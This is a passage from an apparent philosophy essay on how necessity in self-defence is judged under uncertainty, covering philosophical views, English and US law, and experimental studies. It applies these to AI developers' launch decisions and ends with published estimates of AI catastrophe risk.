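Lazar sets aside the general dispute between fact-relative and evidence-relative theories, which Michael Zimmerman addresses directly in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (2007). Zimmerman takes an example from W. D. Ross in which someone borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. Ross first held that the borrower does his duty if and only if the book arrives on time. He accepted the "curious" consequence that a borrower who posts the book carelessly has done his duty if it arrives, while one who posts it carefully has failed if it doesn't. Ross later held that the duty is only to try. Zimmerman rejects both answers and says that the borrower must do whatever gives the best prospect of keeping the promise.

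He calls this the Prospective View and its fact-relative rival the Objective View. According to a review of his book *Living with Uncertainty*, the prospectively best option is the one that is morally most reasonable for the agent to choose. In simple cases, this is the option with the highest expected value, using the probabilities the agent's evidence supports.

Zimmerman's main argument uses a type of case that Donald Regan introduced and Frank Jackson later adapted. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) sets out Zimmerman's version. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She can give him one of three drugs or do nothing. The values in brackets are Zimmerman's.

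| Option | What Jill's evidence supports | Expected value | What it would in fact do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | Cure him completely |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | Cure him partially |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | Kill him |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | Leave him permanently ill |

A conscientious doctor would give drug B. If the Objective View were true, this would be wrong, and Jill would know it, because she is sure that either A or C would cure John completely. But Zimmerman holds that conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe to be wrong overall. He concludes that giving drug B is not wrong, and that the Objective View is false.

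The argument depends on the unusual structure of Jill's case, in which, if the Objective View is true, she chooses something she believes to be wrong. According to a review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, ordinary examples of playing safe do not refute the Objective View. A doctor who withholds a risky drug because it might be harmful does not know whether withholding it is wrong, so she isn't choosing something she believes to be wrong.

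*A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter 2012) discusses Parfit's version of the same problem. A hundred miners are all in one of two shafts, and the water is rising. The rescuers don't know which shaft holds the miners. Flooding one shaft gives a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of killing everyone, while flooding both will certainly save 90. Someone who knew all the facts would flood the empty shaft, but the only responsible choice for the rescuers is to flood both. Parfit holds that people deciding what to do can ignore the fact-relative sense of "ought".

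The miners case is also a problem for Parfit's own definition of the evidence-relative sense, on which an act is wrong if it would be wrong were things as the evidence indicates. Kiesewetter points out that all the rescuers' beliefs are true, including that the miners are in one of the shafts and that the rescuers don't know which. If we apply the definition by supposing that these beliefs are true and then working out what the facts require, it forbids flooding both shafts. Lazar's definition avoids the problem because it compares risks. AI developers need such a comparison because their evidence supports only probabilities.

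Going slowly with AI can be like choosing drug B. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that advanced AI is easy or hard to control. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe in each case.

| Option | If AI is easy to control | If AI is hard to control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 4% | 40% | 22% |
| Go slowly | 6% | 12% | 9% |
| Never launch | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Launching now is best if AI is easy to control, and never launching is best if it is hard. The developer therefore knows that going slowly is not the best option, but should still choose it if it wants the lowest risk on the evidence. Critics cannot refute a slow programme by showing that another option would certainly have been better. However, the advantage of going slowly is small. If it carried a 15% risk in the hard case, its average risk would rise to 10.5%, and never launching would be the best choice.

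### Replies from objectivists

Peter Graham defends the Objective View by denying that conscientious people always avoid what they believe to be wrong. He thinks they weigh meeting their obligations against avoiding the most serious wrongs. Killing John would be a much worse wrong than curing him only partially, so on this account Jill can conscientiously give drug B while believing that doing so is wrong. Zimmerman answers that Graham's view differs from his own only in terminology. That seems right about Jill's choice, since both views lead her to drug B. But the terminology can matter afterwards, because people harmed by a careful developer's launch have a complaint if the launch was wrong that they may not have if it was merely unlucky.

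Smith attacks the same premise by supposing that Jill's evidence makes it 0.9998 likely that the Objective View itself is correct. Drug B is still the wisest choice, although by choosing it Jill runs a 0.9998 risk of doing wrong. Zimmerman accepts that conscientious people sometimes run such risks. Smith sees no reason why they may accept a 0.99998 chance of doing wrong but not certainty. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman’s Ignorance and Moral Obligation* also argues that a conscientious person can rationally choose an option that is certain to be wrong, at least when she is uncertain about fundamental moral questions.

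Smith's more serious objection turns Zimmerman's argument against Zimmerman's own view. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe treatment F or G. He knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. At worst, the patient will lose the use of a foot if she is left untreated, or the use of a hand if she is given either treatment. Smith puts the worst outcomes at −30 for no treatment, −110 for F and −160 for G. A reliable senior colleague then tells Harry that leaving the tremor untreated does not maximise expected value, but does not give him the probabilities. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor might still leave it untreated, to avoid the worst outcomes. If so, he would knowingly act wrongly by the Prospective View, just as Jill does by the Objective View. By Zimmerman's reasoning, Harry's duty would then be to minimise the worst possible loss.

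Smith does not accept that conclusion and takes the parallel to show that the argument proves too much. Zimmerman replies that people ought to do what is prospectively best even if they cannot discover what it is, and that he never meant to help people in Harry's position. Smith answers that only Jill's ignorance made the Prospective View attractive.

The verdict on Harry is less secure than the verdict on Jill. Smith supplies probabilities that the colleague might have in mind, which give doing nothing an expected value of −24 and treatment F one of 7. Someone who saw those figures would probably prescribe F. But the case matters for AI because developers often know what could go wrong but lack reliable probabilities. If nobody can estimate AI risk well enough to calculate an expected value, the Prospective View may not tell a developer what to do, and an instruction to avoid the worst outcome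 might appeal more. That instruction would be little help to a developer that thinks inaction could also end in human extinction, since the worst outcomes of acting and not acting would then be equally bad.

Thomson supports the fact-relative view by appeal to advice. She thinks that someone asked for moral advice should find out what is actually the case, not just what the person asking believes. A pharmacist who knows that drug A is the cure will tell Jill to give A, and would be surprised to hear that Jill's duty was to give B until he spoke. Zimmerman can reply that the advice changes what Jill ought to do by changing her evidence. This explains why she should listen, but it fits less well with the thought that the pharmacist was answering the question she had already asked. Neither Thomson's argument nor this reply shows that Jill should have guessed between A and C before he arrived.

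Parfit holds that only facts provide reasons for action, and Kiesewetter argues that this leaves him with a dilemma about why evidence should matter. If the evidence-relative "ought" implies no reasons, it is unclear why it should govern anyone's decisions. Parfit could say that it rests on apparent reasons, meaning those an agent would have if things were as they seem to her. But she doesn't have to care about the reasons she would have if a stranger's beliefs were true, so Parfit must explain why she should care about the reasons she would have if her own beliefs were true. An evidence-relative account of necessity avoids the dilemma if it says that evidence itself provides reasons, for instance that evidence of danger to other people is a reason not to expose them to that danger.

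### Why expected totals are not enough

The comparisons in the developer's table add up probabilities and treat every point as interchangeable. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin rejects the natural assumption that a defender who lacks full knowledge should simply compare expected harm with expected good, and he proposes a more sophisticated account of proportionality instead.

An invented case shows how comparing options by their expected harms and benefits can go wrong. An attacker is equally likely to be a murderer or someone who only wants to give the defender a vicious pinch. The defender has two devices, and either will stop the attack. The first will kill the attacker only if she is a murderer, and the second only if she is a pincher. Each device has the same expected benefit and the same 50% chance of killing someone, but only the first is acceptable. Giving the pincher's death extra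 weight, as Lazar's idea of morally weighted harm allows, could repair the calculation. But the defender would then have to consider who would be harmed, and for what, in each possible outcome before working out any average.

The same problem affects the fast programme. Its figures, a 3% AI risk and 6 points of averted risk, don't show whether AI would cause catastrophe only in worlds that were heading for one anyway, or only in worlds that would otherwise have been safe.

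| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from other causes, as without AI | 4% | 4% |
| AI prevents a catastrophe | 3% | 6% |
| AI causes a catastrophe in a world that was already doomed | 3% | none |
| AI causes a catastrophe in a world that would have been safe | none | 3% |
| Total risk | 7% | 7% |

Programme 1 never kills anyone who would otherwise have survived, while Programme 2 has a 3% chance of doing so. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die has a reason to prefer Programme 1, even though the totals are the same. A developer that gives only its estimates of AI risk and averted risk has not said which kind of programme it is running.

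Expected totals also leave out who bears the harm. Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, develops an account of necessity for soldiers who must act under uncertainty, and holds that unavoidable harms should fall on those most responsible for the circumstances. A calculation of expected deaths would not distinguish a programme that endangered mainly its builders from one that endangered the same number of strangers.

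### When someone else might act

Defenders may also be uncertain about what other people will do. *Necessity and Other-Defence* considers threats that more than one person could avert. Suppose one rescuer could stop an attack by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and another could stop it by inflicting only three. On an agent-centred view, each must choose the least harmful of his own options, so the first may inflict five. On a target-centred view, the necessity condition is meant to spare the target needless harm, whoever would inflict it, so only inflicting three is permissible.

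The paper defends the target-centred view with a variant of the conscientious driver case, in which a pedestrian in the car's path can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade. A third person can, and will, press a button that raises spikes from the road, stopping the car and only injuring the driver. If the pedestrian's only justification for harming the driver is that it will save his life, he has no reason to kill her when someone else is about to save him with less harm. Necessity already depends on things outside the defender's control, such as how vulnerable the attacker is, so excluding other people's options would be arbitrary.

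However, the pedestrian may not know that help is coming. If a victim thinks there is a 90% chance that a rescuer will step in, and the rescuer would in fact do so, killing the attacker is unnecessary by the facts. The paper holds that killing him can still be permissible on the evidence if the victim cannot know that he will be rescued. So in practice, defenders may often have to act as if only their own options counted.

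Lazar's comparison can be used to calculate how much the other person's likely conduct matters. Suppose a developer can run only the fast programme, but a rival might run the slow one if the developer stands aside. If the rival does nothing, the risk from other causes stays at 10%. With an 80% chance that the rival will act, the fast programme averts 2.8 percentage points more of that risk than standing aside and adds 2.6 points more AI risk, so it passes. With a 90% chance, it averts only 2.4 points more and adds 2.55, so it fails. The fast programme passes only if the chance that the rival will act is below about 86%.

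Several developers could therefore each be justified, on their own evidence, in running a fast programme because none expects the others to be careful. Yet each of those programmes might be unnecessary by the facts, because one of the other developers would have run a slow programme if the rest had stood aside. *Necessity and Other-Defence* notes that what people may do on the evidence depends on how well they can communicate and coordinate. A credible promise from one developer to proceed slowly could remove another's justification for going fast.

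This argument is limited because the target-centred condition covers only the choice between ways of achieving the same defensive aim, not the choice of aim. A rival's safer programme for preventing pandemics, for example, would not make a developer's riskier programme for preventing nuclear war unnecessary. If a developer says only that AI will reduce "other dangers", it is unclear which alternatives it has to consider.

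### How lay people judge mistaken defenders

Both sides of the dispute claim support from common opinion, and psychologists have tested some of those claims. In one of several experiments reported in *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (Robinson and Darley 1995), participants read about a man legally carrying a gun who kills a person who accosts him on a deserted city street at night. Participants could acquit him or choose a sentence on a scale where 0 meant a conviction without punishment, 1 meant a day in prison, 2 meant two weeks, 4 meant six months and 8 meant 15 years.

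| What happens in the story | Average sentence on the scale |
|---|---|
| He kills a persistent beggar | 7.97 |
| He kills an attacker who he knows is unarmed | 6.66 |
| He kills an armed attacker although he knows he could safely retreat | 4.63 |
| He wrongly believes that the attacker poses a deadly threat | 1.40 |
| He could safely retreat but wrongly believes he can't | 0.49 |
| He kills an armed attacker in genuine self-defence | 0.14 |

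The two stories about retreat bear most directly on necessity. In both, the killing was unnecessary by the facts, because the man could have retreated safely. Participants sentenced him to nearly ten months on average if he knew this and to less than a day if he didn't. They were somewhat harsher when he was wrong about the threat itself. These results show that people care about what a defender believes, but they don't show whether people think a mistaken killing is justified or merely excused, since a light sentence fits either view. Robinson and Darley classify such mistakes as excuses.

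Robinson and Darley tested the distinction more directly in *Testing Competing Theories of Justification* (1998). They compared the theory that an act is justified because it avoids a greater harm with the theory that it is justified because the person acted for the right reason. They found that lay intuitions fit the first theory and not the second. This result favours judging necessity by the facts.

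More recent experiments suggest the opposite. In *The Folk Ethics of Self-Defense*, Olsen, García Olier and Willemsen (2025) asked people to rate killings in self-defence from 1 (clearly impermissible) to 9 (clearly permissible). The attacker posed a real threat in some versions and only seemed to in others, but the defender always reasonably believed he was in danger.

| Experiment | Participants | Real threat | Apparent threat |
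|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract story, each person reads one version | 202 | 7.73 | 7.28 |
| Three detailed stories, each person reads one version | 331 | 7.64 | 7.43 |
| Three detailed stories, each person reads both versions | 350 | 8.07 | 7.46 |

All the averages are well above the midpoint of 5. The difference between real and apparent threats was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. The third experiment addressed the objection that philosophers compare cases side by side. Comparing cases made people more sensitive to the facts, but they still judged it permissible to kill someone who posed no real threat. Olsen and colleagues conclude that the results count against the view that only a real threat can make killing permissible. They leave open whether people think the facts make no difference or a small one.

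The participants might have called the killing permissible when they meant only that the defender was not to blame. To reduce this risk, the researchers asked about blame separately, and people in a pilot study showed no sign of confusing the two questions. Another limitation is that all the participants were native English speakers living in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. The researchers left out Americans because of their country's gun laws and polarised views on self-defence.

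The attacker's behaviour is a more important limitation. In every story he points a gun at the defender and threatens to kill him, so he is at fault even if the gun is unloaded. This makes the stories resemble Roulette more than Drama, where the person who dies has done nothing wrong. Olsen and colleagues suggest testing a case in which a woman with a violent stalker shoots a stranger who is running towards her in a forest at night. The stranger's position would be closer to that of people exposed to AI risk, who are not to blame for a developer's mistakes. The defenders in the existing stories also simply believe they are in danger, whereas a developer knows its estimates may be wrong and must still decide how much risk to impose on others.

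## Necessity judged by belief, and mixed standards

In English criminal law, someone who honestly thought he had to use force can rely on that belief even if it was false and unreasonable. This rule comes close to a belief-relative necessity condition. English civil law and many foreign criminal codes are stricter. Several philosophers have proposed mixed standards that judge some questions by the facts and others by the defender's beliefs or evidence.

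### Honest belief in the criminal law

In *R v Gladstone Williams* (1984), the defendant hit a man to protect a youth he thought the man was attacking. In fact the youth had just mugged someone, and the man had wrestled him to the ground to stop him escaping. The trial judge told the jury that Williams's mistake could help him only if it was reasonable. The Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed his conviction. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, explained that a defendant is less likely to have genuinely held an unreasonable belief, but that if he did hold it, the jury must judge him as if it were true.

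In *Beckford v The Queen*, a Jamaican murder appeal, Lord Griffiths explained the rule by saying that a person who believes in facts that would justify self-defence does not intend to act unlawfully. He also dismissed the fear that the rule would let too many false claims succeed, saying that English experience had shown otherwise.

Parliament put the rule into section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, which makes an exception for mistakes due to voluntary intoxication. Under the Act, the defendant's beliefs determine only which circumstances the jury assumes. The jury decides whether the force was reasonable in those circumstances, so a man who expects a slap cannot defend a killing by saying he thought it a fitting response. Parfit's belief-relative sense of "wrong" has the same limit. Under the Act, a chance to retreat is one factor among others, and courts should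 bear in mind that people acting for a legitimate purpose may be unable to "weigh to a nicety" how much force they need.

Suppose a court applied this rule to the developer described earlier, which was convinced that its fast programme carried an AI risk of 1% when the evidence supported 3%. The court would use the developer's 1% figure, and the fast programme would pass the necessity test. The defence would fail only if the prosecution proved that the developer did not believe its own estimate.

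The Model Penal Code, a template for American states' criminal laws, also starts from the defendant's belief. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, points out that it requires only that the defendant "believes" force is immediately necessary, whereas the common law required a reasonable belief. Illinois, for example, still requires one.

However, the Code denies the defence to a defendant who was reckless or negligent in forming his belief if recklessness or negligence is enough for the charge. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Provisions generally applicable to justification* contains a version of this rule. Roughly, a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, while a negligent person fails to notice one that a reasonable person would have noticed. So a man who negligently mistakes a jogger for a murderer and kills him has a defence to murder but not to negligent homicide.

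Under the German rule, which requires a real attack, Williams would have had at most an excuse, because the man he hit was only stopping a mugger. English law can also recognise that such a man was wronged, but it does so by letting him sue in the civil courts.

The House of Lords chose the civil test in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), a claim over a fatal shooting by a police officer. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* (2023), the judges in *Ashley* considered three tests, which correspond roughly to the belief-relative, evidence-relative and fact-relative standards.

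| Test | Can a defender rely on a mistaken belief that he is under attack? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest belief | Yes, if he sincerely held it | English criminal law |
| Reasonable belief | Only if the mistake was reasonable | English civil law |
| Real attack | No, though he may have an excuse | German criminal law |

Lord Scott explained why the criminal and civil tests should differ. Criminal law exists to punish, and the state should generally not punish people for honest mistakes. The civil law of tort protects people's rights against one another and must balance those rights when they conflict. He thought it would be "wholly unacceptable" if one person's unreasonable mistake could set aside another's right not to be attacked. On this reasoning, a sincere developer might escape punishment, but its sincerity would not show that it had respected the rights of the people it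 endangered.

### Making the attacker bear the cost of error

The man Williams hit was blameless, so the English rule cannot rest on the idea that attackers deserve the harm they suffer. Ferzan (2005), in *Justifying Self-Defense*, also gives the defender's beliefs a large role, but for a reason that depends on the attacker's fault.

According to McMahan, Ferzan holds that whether someone may use defensive force at all depends on whether the attacker is in fact culpable. If the attacker is culpable, the defender's beliefs, even unreasonable ones, determine whether his force is necessary and proportionate. This is why Ferzan thinks the killing is justified in Roulette, where the attacker is culpable, and only excused in Drama, where she is not.

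Her reason is that someone must bear the harm when a defender makes a mistake. A culpable attacker has forced the defender to make difficult judgments about necessity and proportionality, so it is fairer for the attacker to suffer from the defender's errors than for the defender to have to run extra risks to avoid them. The defender therefore does not wrong the attacker if he mistakenly uses more force than he needs.

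McMahan's main objection relies on a case he calls the Vicious Pinch. A woman is about to give a man a sharp pinch because he insulted her earlier. She has no excuse. The man thinks she is trying to kill him. He could safely walk away but doesn't notice this, and he believes his only hope is to knock her unconscious. He hits her on the head harder than he realises, crushes her skull and kills her.

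The man is wrong about how serious the threat is, how culpable the woman is, whether he needs to use force and how much harm his blow will do. But the woman is culpable, so on Ferzan's view the necessity and proportionality of his force depend on his beliefs, and he was justified. McMahan thinks this is clearly false. On his view, the man has an excuse if his beliefs were reasonable and is to blame if they were not. McMahan adds that Ferzan's view gives defenders no moral reason to check their beliefs about necessity and proportionality, since they will be justified whatever those beliefs are.

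The case also casts doubt on whether the two halves of Ferzan's view can be separated. How much force is proportionate depends partly on how culpable the attacker is, so facts about culpability cannot matter only at the start. McMahan imagines a woman who tries to shoot a man because she thinks he is about to commit a murder. He is actually an actor rehearsing an outdoor play, which she would have known if she had been more careful, and her gun is unloaded. She is slightly culpable, but the claim that he would be justified in killing her is much less plausible than the claim that the defender is justified in Roulette.

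Ferzan could respond by making the attacker's share of the harm depend on her degree of fault. A would-be murderer would then have to bear the harm from serious mistakes, while the woman who pinches would have to bear it only from small ones, such as a slap when a warning would have been enough. This fits both of McMahan's cases but is less simple than the original view. It also implies that people who are not at fault should bear none of the harm.

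Another of McMahan's objections concerns the kind of fault that counts. A man has secretly loaded his enemy's gun with blanks. She corners him in an alley and fires at him without effect. As she does, a sniper takes aim at him from a basement window that is too small for the man to fire back through. He can survive only by killing his enemy so that her body falls in front of the window. She is culpable and killing her is necessary, so Ferzan's conditions seem to permit it, even though she has nothing to do with the sniper. McMahan is inclined to permit it too, but he cannot find a principled line between killing her and killing a passer-by who happens to be lying to his wife on the phone. Some such line must exist, or almost anyone could be sacrificed for some unrelated wrong. A developer could not use a person's unrelated misdeeds to show that she should bear the harm from its mistakes about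 AI.

### Permission by the evidence, liability by the facts

Frowe judges only liability by the facts. On her account, a victim may kill someone if he reasonably believes that the other person will otherwise kill him and that he himself is innocent. The defender in Drama may therefore kill the actor, although the actor has done nothing to become liable. Ferzan would say this killing is unjustified.

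Frowe argues that a defender following Ferzan's rule is no better informed than one who has to follow a purely fact-relative rule. The defender no longer has to guess correctly whether force is necessary, but still has to guess whether the attacker is culpable, since a person shouting threats might be drugged or hypnotised.

Frowe does not want reasonable beliefs to justify harmful acts in general. She does not think Alice is justified in taking Betty's umbrella, even if Alice reasonably mistakes it for her own. She treats defence as a special case because it is urgent. A victim has no time for the investigation that morality would normally require, and morality cannot require the impossible.

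Steinhoff replies that this argument could equally support a stricter standard. If the victim wrongly does nothing, he dies, but if he wrongly shoots, an innocent person dies. People also need defensive force far less often than umbrellas, so requiring strong evidence before killing would rarely inconvenience anyone, whereas requiring it before taking an umbrella would make daily life unworkable. Steinhoff is right that high stakes alone do not favour leniency. But the victim still has little time, so urgency may be a good reason not to expect him to investigate much.

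Frowe's argument from urgency is much weaker when the person imposing the risk has plenty of time. An AI developer that spends two years preparing a system can investigate far more than Frowe's victim can. Her account might still permit the launch if the evidence strongly supported it, but the argument from urgency would not excuse the developer from gathering that evidence.

### Facts and beliefs together

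Steinhoff's own view, in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, is that justification depends on both the facts and the agent's state of mind. Bill hates Jill and has decided to shoot her in the arm. Unknown to him, Jill is about to murder Bob, and a shot in the arm is the only way to stop her. The shot is necessary and proportionate if judged by the facts alone, but Steinhoff says Bill is still unjustified, because he does not know about the danger to Bob and acts with blatant disregard for morality and the law.

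Steinhoff makes a similar point about a pharmacist who has given Pauline permission to smash his window whenever she likes. If she has forgotten this and smashes it, she violates no right, but she is unjustified because, as far as she knows, she is violating one. Steinhoff holds that whether someone has violated a right is normally a question of fact, while whether she was justified also depends on what she knew or believed.

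The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, who describes Steinhoff's standard of necessity as mixed, discusses the role of motive in lesser-evil cases. Someone who drives a badly injured person to hospital on an expired licence may have a defence even if her reasons for breaking the law are entirely opportunistic, as long as she does what a person with good reasons would do. This fits Steinhoff's view of Bill, because knowing that an act is necessary is different from being moved by that knowledge. A developer that builds AI mainly for profit could therefore still be justified. A developer that did not believe AI was needed to reduce other dangers would be in a weaker position, even if AI turned out to be needed.

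Steinhoff places a duty of precaution on defenders, even against culpable attackers, in order to protect innocent people. Defenders may be wrong about whom they are harming, and a general habit of caution limits the harm their mistakes do. The precautions must also be fair to the defender, so he need not find the least harmful means possible. This rationale applies fully when the people at risk are known to be innocent, and there is then no culpable attacker whose loss of rights could weaken it.

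### Different standards for different purposes

A pluralist can accept several of these verdicts by using each standard to answer a different question. Beliefs might determine blame, evidence might determine what people may do, and facts might determine who owes compensation. Parfit's reasons for keeping all three senses of "wrong" lend some support to this approach, and Lord Scott's explanation of the criminal and civil tests applies the same idea to law.

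McMahan objects to one form of pluralism because he thinks it would be incoherent to tell the defender in Roulette beforehand that he may shoot and then, once the empty chamber is discovered, that shooting was impermissible. He therefore distinguishes the reasonable from the permissible. The pluralist can reply that the two verdicts don't contradict each other if "permissible" has a different sense in each. McMahan also needs two verdicts, so the disagreement is partly about which one the word "permissible" should express.

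Officer W80's case shows a more practical difficulty. In December 2015, armed police in London stopped a car because they believed the people inside had guns and were planning to free two prisoners on their way to court. W80 opened the passenger door and shot Jermaine Baker dead. He later said he thought Baker was reaching for a gun. There was no gun in Baker's bag, but there was an imitation gun in the back of the car. Prosecutors applied the honest-belief test and brought no charges. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, accepted that W80's belief was honest but thought it was unreasonable, and ordered disciplinary proceedings.

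In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the civil test applied to police discipline. As background, it described a 2005 review that had recommended disciplinary arrangements focused more on learning and improvement than on blame. *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* (2025) nevertheless advised the government to return to the criminal test because of concerns about morale and recruitment among armed officers, who often have to make split-second decisions.

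The government agreed. Since 30 June 2026, the disciplinary rule has required officers to use force only when they "honestly believe this to be necessary", according to Weightmans' *Police misconduct and use of force*. The force should also be necessary, proportionate and reasonable. The government's explanation, quoted in the IOPC's *Policy on use of force in transitional cases*, refers to the "perceived unfairness" of the civil test. After the change, the IOPC (2026) dropped disciplinary proceedings against Martyn Blake, an officer whom a jury had acquitted of murdering Chris Kaba.

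Everyone in this dispute could accept that different purposes call for different standards and still disagree about the purpose of police discipline. An honest mistake is a good defence if discipline is mainly a punishment, but if it is mainly a way of protecting the public, an officer who makes unreasonable mistakes with a gun is a danger however honest he is. The same question would arise about stopping an AI developer from launching a system. The developer might regard this as a penalty for an honest difference of opinion, but if the aim is to protect other people, the developer's honesty does not make the system safer.

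### People who are not attackers

Nearly everyone exposed to AI risk is a bystander, and even legal codes that are lenient about defenders' mistakes are less lenient about harm to bystanders. Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Mistake of law as to unlawfulness of force or legality of arrest* (2015), defenders whose use of force is justified can still be prosecuted for recklessly or negligently injuring innocent people or putting them at risk. For example, someone who justifiably shoots at a murderer in a crowded street can be guilty of recklessly endangering the crowd.

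The legal defence closest to a developer's argument is the choice of evils. Under the Pennsylvania Crimes Code, a person may break the law if he believes this is necessary to avoid a harm, so long as that harm is greater than the one the law is meant to prevent. The defendant's belief counts towards necessity, but his opinion does not decide which harm is greater. For offences of recklessness or negligence, he also loses the defence if he was reckless or negligent in judging the necessity or in bringing about the situation that required the choice. A developer that says it must hurry because its rivals will build something worse could therefore lose the defence to such offences if its own carelessness helped to start the race. Hawaii Revised Statutes has a similar defence but requires the harm to be imminent, which would exclude dangers decades away.

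Ferzan's reason for leniency does not apply to bystanders. People exposed to AI risk have not forced a difficult choice on the developer, so there is no reason they should suffer for its mistakes. Some of them have helped pay for AI by using it, but buying a product is not a culpable attack on anyone. On Ferzan's account, a mistaken developer could at most be excused.

AI developers only occasionally have to make urgent decisions. Engineers who find that a widely used system is behaving dangerously might have minutes to decide whether to shut it down, even though hospitals depend on it. It would be unfair to judge them as if they had had a month. A developer deciding whether to build a system, by contrast, has months or years. Competition may shorten that time, but unlike the victim of an attack, the developer can usually choose not to take part.

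The argument about recruitment is harder to dismiss. If a strict standard discouraged responsible people from developing AI, less responsible people might do it instead. Police chiefs made a similar argument to the government, reporting that the number of armed officers had fallen by 583, or 8.8%, since April 2019. But the decline began about 18 months before the Court of Appeal first ruled against W80, and Godwin and Fulford say the court decisions were only part of a complex picture. Even if the recruitment argument is sound, it supports lighter penalties for honest mistakes and does not show that a risk was necessary because someone believed it was.

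Lord Scott's objection to punishing honest mistakes also survives, but it may not help developers much. They do not intend a catastrophe, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on an offence of recklessness or negligence. An honest belief that the risk was tiny might show that a developer was not reckless, because the developer did not knowingly take a serious risk. But that belief would be no defence to a charge of negligence if a reasonable developer would not have held it.

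A developer's beliefs also deserve special distrust because it stands to gain from thinking that AI risk is low and averted risk is high. Under English law, a defendant cannot rely on a mistake he made because he chose to get drunk. A developer does not choose its biases in the same way, but it can choose whether to guard against them, for instance by asking people with no stake in the result to check its estimates.

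A developer's beliefs could still count against it. Suppose the evidence supports a fast programme, but the developer's leaders privately think it adds more risk than it removes, and go ahead for the money. On Steinhoff's view, they would be unjustified for much the same reason as Bill, since they would be exposing other people to a danger they thought unnecessary.

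## How far estimates of AI risk and averted risk diverge

Published estimates of AI risk range from almost zero to near certainty. Estimates of averted risk are harder to find, because forecasters rarely ask how much advanced AI would do to prevent a catastrophe. A developer that says its AI is necessary needs both estimates for each of its options.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a time frame. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but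 the results were not yet available in October 2025, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods.

The wording of the question affects the answer. When the same researchers considered what would follow if AI outperformed humans at every task, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

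Estimates vary even more with who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most, and the adapted question was about "unimpeded" AI.

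Kauk also put the original question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models are probably repeating what people have written, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A developer therefore could not cite the models' agreement as independent evidence.

Surveys of researchers' attitudes to AI risk have produced different results. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers that mostly they are not. But more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. These results may be compatible, since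 researchers can favour a slower pace for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what people have read, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned.

The most useful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It includes 339 experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers.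 In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Medians like these can hide much disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

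Another panel gave much higher estimates because it used a lower threshold for catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died, so its figures are weak evidence of whether AI will kill large numbers of people.

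Definitions do not account for all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

### What developers and their staff say

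Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, has given a figure of about 20%. Sam Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he gave no probability in that statement.

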